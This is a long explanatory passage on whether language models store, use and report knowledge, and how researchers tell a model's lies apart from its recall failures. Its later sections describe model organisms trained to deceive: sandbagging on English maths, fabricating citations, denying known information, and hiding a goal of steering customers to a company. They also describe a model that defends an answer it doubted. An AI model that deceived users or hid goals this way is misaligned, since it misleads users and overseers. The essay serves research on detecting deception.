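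Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used the same kind of training on a model that thinks before it answers. Its score rose from 60% to 70% on trivia questions and by about four points on the Google questions, which it had not trained on. But its thinking did not look any better. Often the right answer just came up earlier, and Ma and Hewitt say the model sometimes seems only to guess more accurately. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) states more confidently that such training teaches models to navigate their stored knowledge. It reports better recall of common facts that the model previously could not produce.

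### Recall or inference?

The invented biographies are the clearest evidence of storage. Allen-Zhu and Li chose each date of birth at random from 67,200 possibilities, so a model that recites the right one has stored it. A correct answer about a real fact is weaker evidence if the model could have inferred it from other information or easily guessed it.

Repeating "Let me think" adds no information about the question. If the repetition turns a model's wrong answer into a right one, the information it needed was already in its parameters. The model may have stored the fact itself, or it may have silently worked it out from other stored facts. The second explanation is less plausible when the answer is arbitrary. In one of Gekhman and colleagues' examples, the question was what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini answered 2019 without thinking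 and 2018, the correct year, after the filler. It is hard to see how anyone would work out 2018 from other facts, although a single correct year could be luck.

Reinforcement learning doesn't supply the answer to a test question either, but it may teach a model what sort of answer tends to be right, so better guessing could account for some of the improvement. Success after a first-token cue is weaker evidence that the model stored the fact, because the cue gives away part of the answer. The evidence is stronger if the model also reaches the answer without the cue, especially on most tries rather than one in 16.

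Related facts are the hardest to interpret. Gemini had evidently stored the order of the kings of Nepal, but it could have found the tenth by counting, without having stored that Birendra was the tenth. In the Boardwalk case, a model that writes that Oasis played its first gig there, and then answers "Oasis", has probably recalled the link by starting from the band. But the filler experiment also shows that a model can do useful work without writing it down, so it may still have used the link even if the link doesn't appear in its thinking.

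## Can a model use information that it cannot state?

A model that uses a link without writing it down might still name the link if asked. But the travel company's model cited the brickwork when asked why it kept sending Oasis fans down the Boardwalk's street. Similarly, an amnesic patient can write "limerick" because he has just read the word, without remembering that he read it. Most experiments on language models show either that information affects what a model does or that the model doesn't report it, but not both.

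Agolli, a philosopher, offers definitions that help to sort the evidence. A system *contains* information if someone examining its internal states could in principle recover it. It *uses* the information if the information actually shapes which conclusions it reaches, or which ones it keeps when somebody challenges them. The information is *available* to the system's self-assessment if it shapes the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. (Tulving and Pearlstone used "available" differently, for any word that was in memory at all, which is closer to Agolli's "contains".)

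Agolli thinks that even if something in a language model is sensitive to its mistakes, we can't safely assume, as we tend to with people, that the model can draw on it when it checks its work. The model might drop a bad conclusion because of a signal that has no influence on what it says about that conclusion.

### What a model contains but does not report or act on

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had Mistral 7B answer trivia questions and compared ways of telling its right answers from its wrong ones. These included asking the model whether its answer was true and using a probe that read the activations at the words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the probe scored the right one higher 85% of the time, and the model's own verdict did so 74% of the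 time. On mathematics problems the figures were 92% and 60%.

The comparison slightly favors the probe. It was trained on answers to similar questions that were already marked right or wrong, while the model had to judge its answers without such training. Probes also transferred poorly. When Orgad and colleagues tested them on a different set of questions, the probes rarely did better than a method that used only the probabilities the model had assigned to its answer. The exceptions were mostly pairs of question sets that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. So the probe had probably not learned a general signal of correctness.

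Still, the probe detected something that the model's answers did not reflect. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped most on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. These included some where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one only occasionally.

Llama 3.1 8B seems to contain information about whether a question has an answer, but makes little use of it. One test used 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 had no definite answer, for example because they asked for a prediction or contained a contradiction. A probe that read the model's activations just before the reply separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, slightly less than the roughly 27% of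 answerable ones it declined. The signal of unanswerability in its activations was, on average, slightly stronger for the unanswerable questions it answered than for those it declined, so a faint signal does not explain these errors.

Less interesting explanations are also possible. The answerable questions came from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones did not, so the probe may have learned to recognize the style of quiz questions. Replying to an unanswerable question isn't always a mistake, since someone who asks what cities will look like in 2100 presumably wants more than "I don't know". And a model that declines an answerable question may lack the information needed to answer it. A better test would be to strengthen the signal in the activations and check whether the model then declines more often.

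### Does confidence change what a model does?

The best evidence that models use information about their own reliability comes from work on confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it the answer and accuracy of a fictitious second model and let it change its own answer. They measured its initial confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. The model readily changed its answer after contrary advice when its initial confidence was below a certain level, but abruptly stopped doing so above that level.

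Both the model's confidence and whether it could see its first answer affected how often it changed that answer. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid the first one and 13.1% of the time when they left it in view. A model seems to sometimes stick to an answer just because it can see that it has already given it.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, manipulated a model's confidence directly. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain, then pushed its activations towards or away from a pattern typical of confident trials. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

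That is a large effect, but the pattern came from comparing trials where the model strongly preferred its best answer to the fifth option with trials where the preference was weak. Part of the pattern may therefore mean only "don't pick option five". A result for GPT-4o avoids this problem. Its confidence, measured when there was no fifth option, was a far better predictor of when it would later abstain than the difficulty of the question was.

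The models could partly state their confidence, so it isn't a clear example of information that a model uses but can't state. They rated their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and these ratings helped to predict whether they would abstain, even after controlling for the probabilities. The activations just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either measure captured, but it is unclear how much of the extra information the models use.

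### Asking a model about its own processing

Models are less good at reporting how they reach an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its model Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimates the sum roughly while another works out its exact last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help.

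Thinking before answering may narrow the gap between the information a model uses and what it reports. Freedman and Toni compared the reason a model gave for a choice with the feature that best explained that choice. For GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3, the two matched more often with thinking than without it, whether the choice was about drugs, policies or software. For Ministral 3, they matched less often with thinking, but its thinking and non-thinking versions were separately trained models.

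A model can also learn to predict its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical questions. At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common behaviour. After training on 30,000 examples, they did better, including on kinds of question outside the training. A model also predicted itself more accurately than a second model trained on the same record of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the record didn't contain. But it succeeded only on simple tasks, and it may simply have worked out its answer to the hypothetical question and reported the result, without inspecting its own workings.

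To test self-report more directly, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern for dust. Lindsey then added that pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best injection strength and location in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

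In one failed trial, with the pattern for "ocean" in its activations, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept had plainly affected the reply, even though the model denied detecting it. Lindsey allows that the model may have registered the injection but that something else, such as a trained tendency to refuse, kept it from saying so. If so, the denial was closer to withholding.

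Even when a model does report an injected thought, it may have detected only that something was odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Claude's success, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart even when the researchers offered "the prompt did it" as a possible answer.

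*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability in eight smaller models to report changes to their activations. Across more than 11,000 pairs of trials, one with a change and one without, the models' reports distinguished the two 50.07% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet probes detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models Ferrara tested this way. In one model, Qwen2.5 7B, some of the information affected the confidence of the answer but not the answer itself. It gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, with less confidence when there had been a change.

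A network can contain information in Agolli's sense without having learned anything, so a high probe score shows less than it might seem to. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activations on one of nine short sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. But the probe was also right 37.2% of the time before training began, when the network's parameters were random.

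By the end of its basic training, OLMo answered correctly 89.6% of the time, although nobody had taught it the task. When Rubin and colleagues made the change six layers deeper in the network, its accuracy fell to 37.7%. A tester who tried only the deeper layer would therefore have badly underestimated what the model could report.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) comes closest to the case of the walking tours. It describes putting a "pain state" into a model, meaning a pattern of activations associated with pain, not necessarily anything the model feels. The state changed the model's behaviour, and a probe could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. But asking the model about the state, in any of the ways tried, produced no more reports of it than comparable control conditions did, with one small exception of 2.2 percentage points.

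Even so, the model could learn to name the state without error. Ferrara likewise trained a model to report changes to its activations, and the model then judged all 200 test trials correctly, including 100 with changes of a kind it had not trained on. Nobody yet knows whether these models were unable to report the information before training. Training may have uncovered an ability they already had, in which case ordinary questions had failed to elicit the information. It may instead have built a new mechanism for one particular task, as Singh and colleagues suspect it can, in which case the models could not have reported the information before.

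### When the verdict deserves less trust than the conclusion

Agolli argues that it can be a mistake for a model to discard a conclusion that it says it can't justify. For example, an agent that looks for security flaws in software might conclude that a function is unsafe. A reliable evaluator then warns that the agent's reasoning is probably defective, but doesn't point to any error. The agent accepts the warning when it assesses itself, but still concludes that the function is unsafe.

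If an evaluator flags a thousand such conclusions and its warnings are right nine times in ten, 900 of the conclusions come from bad reasoning and 100 from good reasoning. An agent gains one point for keeping a conclusion that came from good reasoning, loses one for keeping a conclusion that came from bad reasoning, and gets nothing for dropping either. Dropping all of them scores 0, and keeping all of them scores 100 − 900 = −800. If the agent has no other information, it should obey the warnings.

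But suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 well-founded cases and only 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Its self-assessment can't consult this signal. It relies on a clue of its own, such as a fallible check of the disputed step. Agolli distributes the cases like this:

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's clue | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What the agent does |
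|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps the conclusion and approves of it |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps the conclusion but judges it unjustified |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Drops the conclusion despite approving of it |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Drops the conclusion and disapproves of it |

The self-assessment accepts the 60 conclusions for which it has its clue and rejects the other 940. It is right about 920 of the 1,000, but most of these successes are in the bottom row, where the agent would drop the conclusion anyway. Letting the self-assessment veto conclusions changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those cases, so the veto would cut the agent's score from 50 to 37.

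The advantage is narrow and depends on treating the harm of a bad conclusion as equal to the benefit of a good one. If bad conclusions did a third more harm than good ones did good, as seems quite likely for an agent advising on drug interactions, the 44 would outweigh the 57 and the veto would be the better policy. The signal also has to be very reliable. If it had been present in 15% of the ill-founded cases instead of 5%, an agent that followed it would have scored 95 − 135 = −40, and would have done better to drop every conclusion.

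Agolli's results still give the agent reason to recheck a conclusion it disapproves of, even where disapproval is a poor reason to give the conclusion up. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, only 1 of the 39 it approves of is ill-founded, compared with 44 of the 101 it disapproves of. If checking a conclusion before reporting it takes a fifth of a point off the score, checking is worthwhile for the 101 but not for the 39.

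From the outside, however, this agent looks the same as one that is merely stubborn. Agolli's example of a stubborn agent is an auditing agent that decides a company has paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly flags the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. To tell the two agents apart, someone has to check whether the agent's conclusion or its self-assessment is usually right when they disagree, because the self-assessment's overall accuracy doesn't show this.

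Agolli says that no current system is known to fit the full description. The experiments on probes and confidence concern whether an answer is correct, but the example needs a signal of whether the *reasoning* was sound. Bad reasoning can still lead to a true conclusion. Nobody has shown that such a signal guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining inaccessible to its self-assessment. Agolli proposes a two-part test. Changing the signal while leaving the warning alone should change which conclusions the agent keeps but not what it says about them. Changing the evaluator's track record should change what the agent says, but not what it keeps when the signal is strong. Researchers can already strengthen or suppress patterns in a model's activations, as Lindsey did, but they would first have to find the signal.

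## When is a false answer a lie rather than a failure to retrieve?

Agolli's agent reports a conclusion that it judges unjustified, but it isn't lying, because it still believes the conclusion. A liar says something she believes to be false. If the man at the party introduces Jethro as Jeremy because his mind has gone blank, he has made a mistake, even though he knows the name. He would be lying if he said "Jeremy" to hide the guest's identity from his host. He says the same words in both cases and has the right name in memory, but he has it in mind as he speaks only when he lies.

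Most definitions of lying also require that the speaker wants to be believed, which is why an actor on stage isn't lying. A model's intentions are at least as hard to establish as its beliefs, so some researchers leave intention out and look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false. (On some definitions a knowing falsehood can be true by accident. A model that wrongly believed the Stone Roses had started at the Boardwalk, and said "Oasis" to mislead a user, would be stating one.)

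### What a model says with and without pressure

Many tests of honesty in language models only check answers against the facts, so a model that knows more looks more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate honesty from accuracy with 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to say something false. In one, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents after an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure.

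Each situation Ren and colleagues use involves one statement that has a checkable answer. They record what the model says about it under pressure. They also ask about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. The model is honest if what it said under pressure matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the truth. If the neutral answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, the researchers record that it has no belief and do not count its statement under pressure as a lie.

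Suppose a Stone Roses fan club asks a model to write a plaque for the Boardwalk and makes clear that members would love to read that their band started there. The model writes that it did. The plaque is a lie if the model answers "Oasis" whenever someone neutrally asks which famous band played its first gig at the club. If the model answers "the Stone Roses" to that question too, the plaque is an honest mistake. This test correctly classifies a recall failure as honest, but only if the neutral question also names the club and asks for the band. A tester who instead asked where Oasis played its first gig would get the answer "the Boardwalk", and might wrongly conclude that the model had lied on the plaque.

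Ten of the models that Ren and colleagues tested in early 2025, which developers have since replaced, lied in 27% to 63% of the situations. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly) but less honest (−0.60). Some of the second correlation may come from the scoring, because a model with no consistent belief about a statement can't be scored as lying about it. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, so more of their answers could be counted as lies.

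To check the benchmark's labels, the researchers told GPT-4o to step out of its role and asked whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases. This is decent support for the labels, but a model could also identify an answer as false by re-evaluating it, even if it had not retrieved the truth when it wrote the answer.

### Does a belief held elsewhere count?

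In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a model as lying only if it knows it is lying in the context where it gives the false answer. They report that earlier papers by Wang and colleagues and by Kretschmar and colleagues count a model as lying if it holds the contrary belief in any context.

The two rules give different results for the Boardwalk model. It holds the right belief when a question names Oasis, so under the any-context rule it lies every time it credits the Stone Roses. Under the stricter rule it lies only if it had retrieved Oasis when it answered. The stricter rule fits the man at the party much better. It also makes more sense for anyone building a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues want detectors to pick up whatever happens inside a model when it lies, and that may be absent when the model has merely failed to recall something.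 A detector that didn't flag such a failure would then be correct, but a tester using the any-context rule would mark it wrong.

The looser rule is attractive in practice because a good liar keeps lying when questioned, so evidence of what it believes nearly always has to come from another context. But we can use that evidence without accepting that a belief held in another context is enough to make an answer a lie. A suspect's diary may show that he knew where the money was when he wrote it, but his false answer at the interview was a lie only if he still remembered.

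### Three grounds for saying that a model believes something

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives three criteria for saying that a model believes a statement in a given context, and meeting any one of them is enough.

One criterion is whether the context states the fact. If a user pastes in an article stating that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the model then tells him the band was the Stone Roses, the model didn't need to recall the fact from training. The earlier article that elicited the fact by stopping just before the club's name doesn't meet this criterion, because it didn't state the fact. The criterion assumes that the model took in what it was given. That is safe enough for a paragraph, but a model could overlook one sentence in a 300-page history of Manchester music.

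Another criterion is neutral elicitation. The context must contain a pressure or incentive that a tester would expect to produce the false statement, given how the model was trained. When she removes it, changing as little else as possible, the model must state the truth with high probability. The earlier test for withholding, deleting the pub quiz company's instruction, also works here. If the instruction was to mislead customers, and the chatbot says "Oasis" ten times out of ten without it, then by this criterion the chatbot believed all along that the answer was "Oasis".

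It is important to change as little as possible in this test. Pasting in an article about Oasis would also bring out the right answer, but it adds a cue and removes no pressure, so it doesn't count as evidence of a lie. A long instruction might also make a fact harder to recall, regardless of its content. A tester could check by replacing it with an equally long instruction about something unrelated, such as how to format dates. If the model still fails, the original instruction's demand for a lie probably wasn't the cause.

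Hollinsworth and colleagues used neutral elicitation to find multiple-choice questions that a model answered with the same letter in ten tries out of ten. They then asked each of these questions again, adding a note that the answer key marked a different letter as correct. One model chose C all ten times on a question about the Stone Age. When told that the key marked D as correct, it described C in its thinking as a strong candidate for the real answer, decided that it had to go along with D, and wrote a confident defence of D that never mentioned the key.

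The answer may be sincere even though it looks like a lie, because an answer key is evidence. A student who hears that the key says D may sincerely change her mind. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that present new evidence for the false claim for this reason. In the answer-key experiment, the researchers partly avoided the problem by testing a different statement. They asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key, and supplied the reply "Yes". That reply is false even if the key had persuaded the model, but it is a knowing falsehood only if the model could tell what it would otherwise have said.

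The remaining criterion, belief instilled by training, is met if a model is known to predict some body of training text well and could not have done so without internalising that the statement is true. The Boardwalk model may well meet it, since it completes "Oasis played their first gig at" with "the Boardwalk" and presumably learned to do so from articles that said the same.

Read literally, this criterion would count recall failures as knowing falsehoods. It doesn't mention the context in which the model speaks, so a belief acquired in training counts in every context. A recall failure is an error about a fact the model did learn in training. GPT-5 would therefore count as lying, on at least one question, about each of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found it had encoded but could not reliably recall.

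Predicting "the Boardwalk" after "Oasis" may require only a link from the band to the club, in which case the model never had to learn the fact in a form that covers the reversed question. That would excuse the Boardwalk model's failure, but not GPT-5's failures on questions that run in the same direction as the article, which were less common but not rare.

Hollinsworth and colleagues treat well-known facts separately because a tester can assume that any competent model believes them. Restricting the criterion to such facts would prevent most confusion between lies and retrieval failures, since a model that can say Paris is in France will say so however it is asked. But it is hard to decide which facts are well known enough. Even though Tom Cruise is very famous, GPT-4 could name his mother when asked about him but couldn't name him when asked who her son was.

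A better restriction is to count a belief instilled by training only if the model also gives the fact when asked the same question with nothing pushing it towards a falsehood. The neutral question shows that the model can retrieve the fact when asked that way. The restriction doesn't help when the training itself pushes the model towards the falsehood, because the tester can't remove that pressure by editing the prompt.

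### Prompts that change what a model believes

A tester who uses neutral elicitation assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the pressure returns. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it may not. They used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Without that prompt, Gemini says that it is Gemini, so a tester comparing the two answers would record a lie. But the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak, and they concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

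Smith and colleagues doubt that the model is simply following its instructions, because telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did giving models the roles in MASK. When they told models playing those roles to stop and describe themselves, the models almost always went back to their real identity.

MASK has a different problem, because the model may treat the exchange as fiction. Given the secret service prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When asked who would write MASK's prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that takes the exchange for fiction says false things without trying to make anyone believe them. So the Qwen prompt may have produced a sincere error and the MASK prompt may have produced acting, but simply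 comparing answers would make both look like lies.

Smith and colleagues think it is especially hard to infer a model's beliefs from its behavior. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does if we know what it wants, and food and safety are good guesses. Nobody is sure what, if anything, a language model wants. In a plain conversation it also only talks, so an observer has no other behavior to compare with its words. An agent that can move money or edit files gives an observer more evidence. It would be easier to catch the travel company's model lying than a chatbot, because the model's routes might contradict its explanations.

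### Models trained to lie

Researchers who want to test lie detectors often fine-tune a model to say something false. This is one kind of model organism, a model trained to have a known trait so that others can test methods for finding it. But training a model to say that the sky is green doesn't guarantee that it still believes the sky is blue. It might now believe the new claim, or it might produce the words as a reflex.

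Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be bluffing, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. To tell which, they suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is visibly sceptical. If it just keeps whining, the behaviour is probably a learned habit. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so without representing what Alice will believe, and it may not retrieve the right answer at all.

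Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models with public parameters and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For three of the families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The best evidence came from models trained to assume that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. But when Cooney and colleagues tested these models in new situations, the version trained to assume a woman assumed a man 23% of the time.

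Asking these models about themselves doesn't establish whether a false answer is a lie or a failure to retrieve. Many are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four hidden traits that nobody had trained into it on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, on two Qwen models that reason before they answer. One fabricates academic citations when asked about AI safety, and another deliberately fails maths questions in English but not in Spanish. A third assumes the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "allée". When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, and then denies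 it.

The researchers kept only the conversations in which the thinking showed the belief. But they had also trained the models on such thinking, so a model might have learned to recite it. They therefore tested models in situations unlike the training. The gender models used the intended gender in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. On 94% of new questions, the maths models reasoned about failing on purpose. This is much better evidence than there was for earlier model organisms, but the tests covered only six of the 13 models.

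Lie detectors did far worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50. A probe trained on facts stated under honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.85 with prompted models to 0.52 with these. A classifier based on how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions, asked after the suspected lie, fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another language model that read the thinking scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected the lies by reading the thinking.

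Only one of the three drops in detector scores is good evidence that trained lies are harder to detect than prompted ones. Cooney and colleagues also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The first two detectors did no better than guessing there either, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so the training probably caused its drop.

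The selection also has a drawback that no better experiment of this kind would remove. To show that a model believes what it denies, someone has to detect the lie, so the test set contains only lies that somebody can already detect, and these may not be the ones that matter most.

### One denial in two contexts

Hollinsworth and colleagues took one version of each of those seven kinds of model and asked each whether it had a particular hidden goal. Answering "no" was a lie when the goal was the model's own and honest when it was another model's. They deleted the thinking, which would have revealed the lies, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and ran a probe on the activations. They had trained the probe almost entirely on falsehoods that anyone could spot from the transcript.

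They also trained an eighth model, whose honesty depends on one line of its system prompt. If the line identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, as it did in 158 of 159 test conversations. It never does this when the line identifies the user as a free-tier customer. It tells both kinds of customer that it has no such goal.

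Under the any-context rule, both denials are lies, because the model has the goal in one of the two contexts. But at a strict cut-off, the probe flagged 94% of the enterprise lies and only 2% of the free-tier denials. The word "enterprise" doesn't explain the gap by itself, because the probe also cleared honest denials from enterprise conversations. Given a random lie and a random honest denial from those conversations, it rated the lie as more deceptive 99.7% of the time.

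This supports the view that what a model believes about itself can differ between contexts, but it doesn't quite show that the free-tier denial is honest. The probe still ranked those denials above honest answers 75% of the time, so some trace of the difference may remain. What the user asked also matters. "I have no hidden goal in this conversation" would be true, but "I never promote Bird Labs to anyone" would be false. If the model holds that information somewhere but can't reach it on the free tier, the failure is much like the one at the Boardwalk.

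For the other models, the probe ranked lies above honest denials 90% to 94% of the time for four of the seven, and 81% and 83% of the time for the two gender models. Checking how strongly each model leaned towards admitting the lie worked about as well on average, so the activations added little information beyond the models' own answers.

The exception was the model that fails English maths on purpose, where the probe scored only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe was right and the model didn't fully believe, at that moment, that it had the goal. In its thinking, the model tended to write that it was *trained to* underperform, but not that it *does*. An activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, also did worst on this case. The probe's score rose to 93% when the conversation already included the model's own answer to a maths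 question, as if the example had reminded the model of what it does.

That may be so, but the example also contained a visible wrong answer, and the probe had learned from that kind of evidence. The researchers had kept only denials where the thinking stated the hidden behaviour, so by Cooney and colleagues' standard, the belief was present. More generally, if a tester can explain every miss by saying that the model didn't really believe it was lying, no result could show that the detector is bad. She needs to decide what counts as belief before she looks at the detector's score.

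### Working out what kind of false answer it is

Suppose a nurse writes, "I've already given him both drugs, so please tell me they're safe together," and a model wrongly says that they are. Nobody instructed the model to lie, but her message puts a lot of pressure on it to reassure her. A tester could check whether the model gave in to that pressure or failed to retrieve what it knew about the drugs.

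1. **Check that the answer is false and that the model asserted it.** Answer keys contain errors. When Cooney and colleagues examined a set of questions about dangerous science that lie-detection research had used, they estimated that about a third might be mislabelled or ambiguous. A model that said it wasn't sure, or that was obviously writing fiction, belongs in another category.
2. **Take away the pressure and ask again in the same words.** Here that means a new conversation with only the question of whether the two drugs are safe together, repeated perhaps ten times. If the model reliably gives the right answer, the pressure made the difference, and the tester goes on to look for a lie. If it is still wrong, she has no reason to call the original answer one.
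3. **If it is still wrong, look for a cue that works.** She rewords the question, starts from the other drug, and supplies the beginning of a textbook passage that stops short of the answer. Reliable success on any of these points to a recall failure. If nothing works, she can provisionally call it ignorance.
4. **If taking away the pressure fixed it, look for the truth in the original conversation.** The thinking may mention the interaction. The model may say the drugs are safe but quietly advise checking the patient's heart every hour. The false answer may also change sensibly with the circumstances, for example disappearing when the nurse says that a doctor will check it. Signs like these point to a lie. If the same words come out whenever a certain phrase appears, whatever else is going on, a reflex is more likely. And if the model goes on defending the answer after she tells it to drop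 any role and that nothing depends on the reply, the prompt may have changed what it believes.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the rewording test to confident errors. It calls an error a semantic illusion if some equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. Ten rewordings gave much the same labels as 30. More attempts can only reclassify confabulations as semantic illusions, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how many of the right answers the model can't reach.

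A tester who only reworded the question would miss the Boardwalk case, however, because "where did Oasis play its first gig?" isn't an equivalent question. Testers can also mistake a lucky guess for knowledge the model can retrieve. For the typical semantic illusion, the two models that Kim and colleagues studied most closely answered correctly on only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, and a model guessing among half a dozen plausible answers could do as well. So a tester should require more than one correct answer and compare the success rate with that of guessing.

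If someone has trained a model to deceive, the tester can look for a condition under which the training doesn't apply, such as asking the maths question in Spanish. Cooney and colleagues warn that if she retrains the model instead, she must not teach it the belief she is trying to verify. They give the same warning about writing the start of the model's reply. Supplying "The answer is" should be harmless, but supplying the beginning of the answer itself might change what the model believes.

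The procedure often can't settle whether a single false answer is a lie or a failure to retrieve. Suppose the model is right about the drugs in six out of ten neutral tries, but in only one out of ten when the nurse pleads with it. If her pleading never turns a wrong answer into a right one, it causes about five of the nine errors, and the model would have made the other four anyway. The counts don't show which of these two groups a particular wrong answer belongs to.

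A transcript can't always show whether a false answer was a lie or a reflex. A model might answer falsely under pressure and correctly once the pressure is removed, write no reasoning, and do nothing else in the conversation that depends on the truth. It may have retrieved the right answer and denied it, or the pressure may have triggered a stock reassurance before it retrieved the answer. Both would produce the same transcript, and only evidence from inside the model could distinguish them.

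## Do readings of a model's internal states show what the model itself knows?

When a model answers "the Stone Roses" to the Boardwalk question, a tester has to look at its activations to find out whether it had also retrieved "Oasis". Activations are long lists of numbers, one list for each token at each layer (successive stage) of the network. Nobody can read them unaided, and the simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe.

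To train one, a researcher takes statements that she knows to be true or false, runs each through the model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token. The probe converts them into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. To calculate w · h, we multiply each activation by its weight and add the results. The constant b shifts this total, and σ converts the shifted total into a number between 0 and 1, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b, without changing the language model, until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Researchers call w a direction because it defines a line through the space of possible activations, with "true" towards one end and "false" towards the other.

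The researcher labels the training statements as true or false, so the probe can learn from those labels to give correct answers that the model doesn't know. Suppose every training statement about Oasis were true. Activations preserve a good deal about which words the model has read, so the probe could learn to score anything containing "Oasis" highly. It would then mark "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" as true even if the model had never stored the fact. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task.

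### How much can the probe learn by itself?

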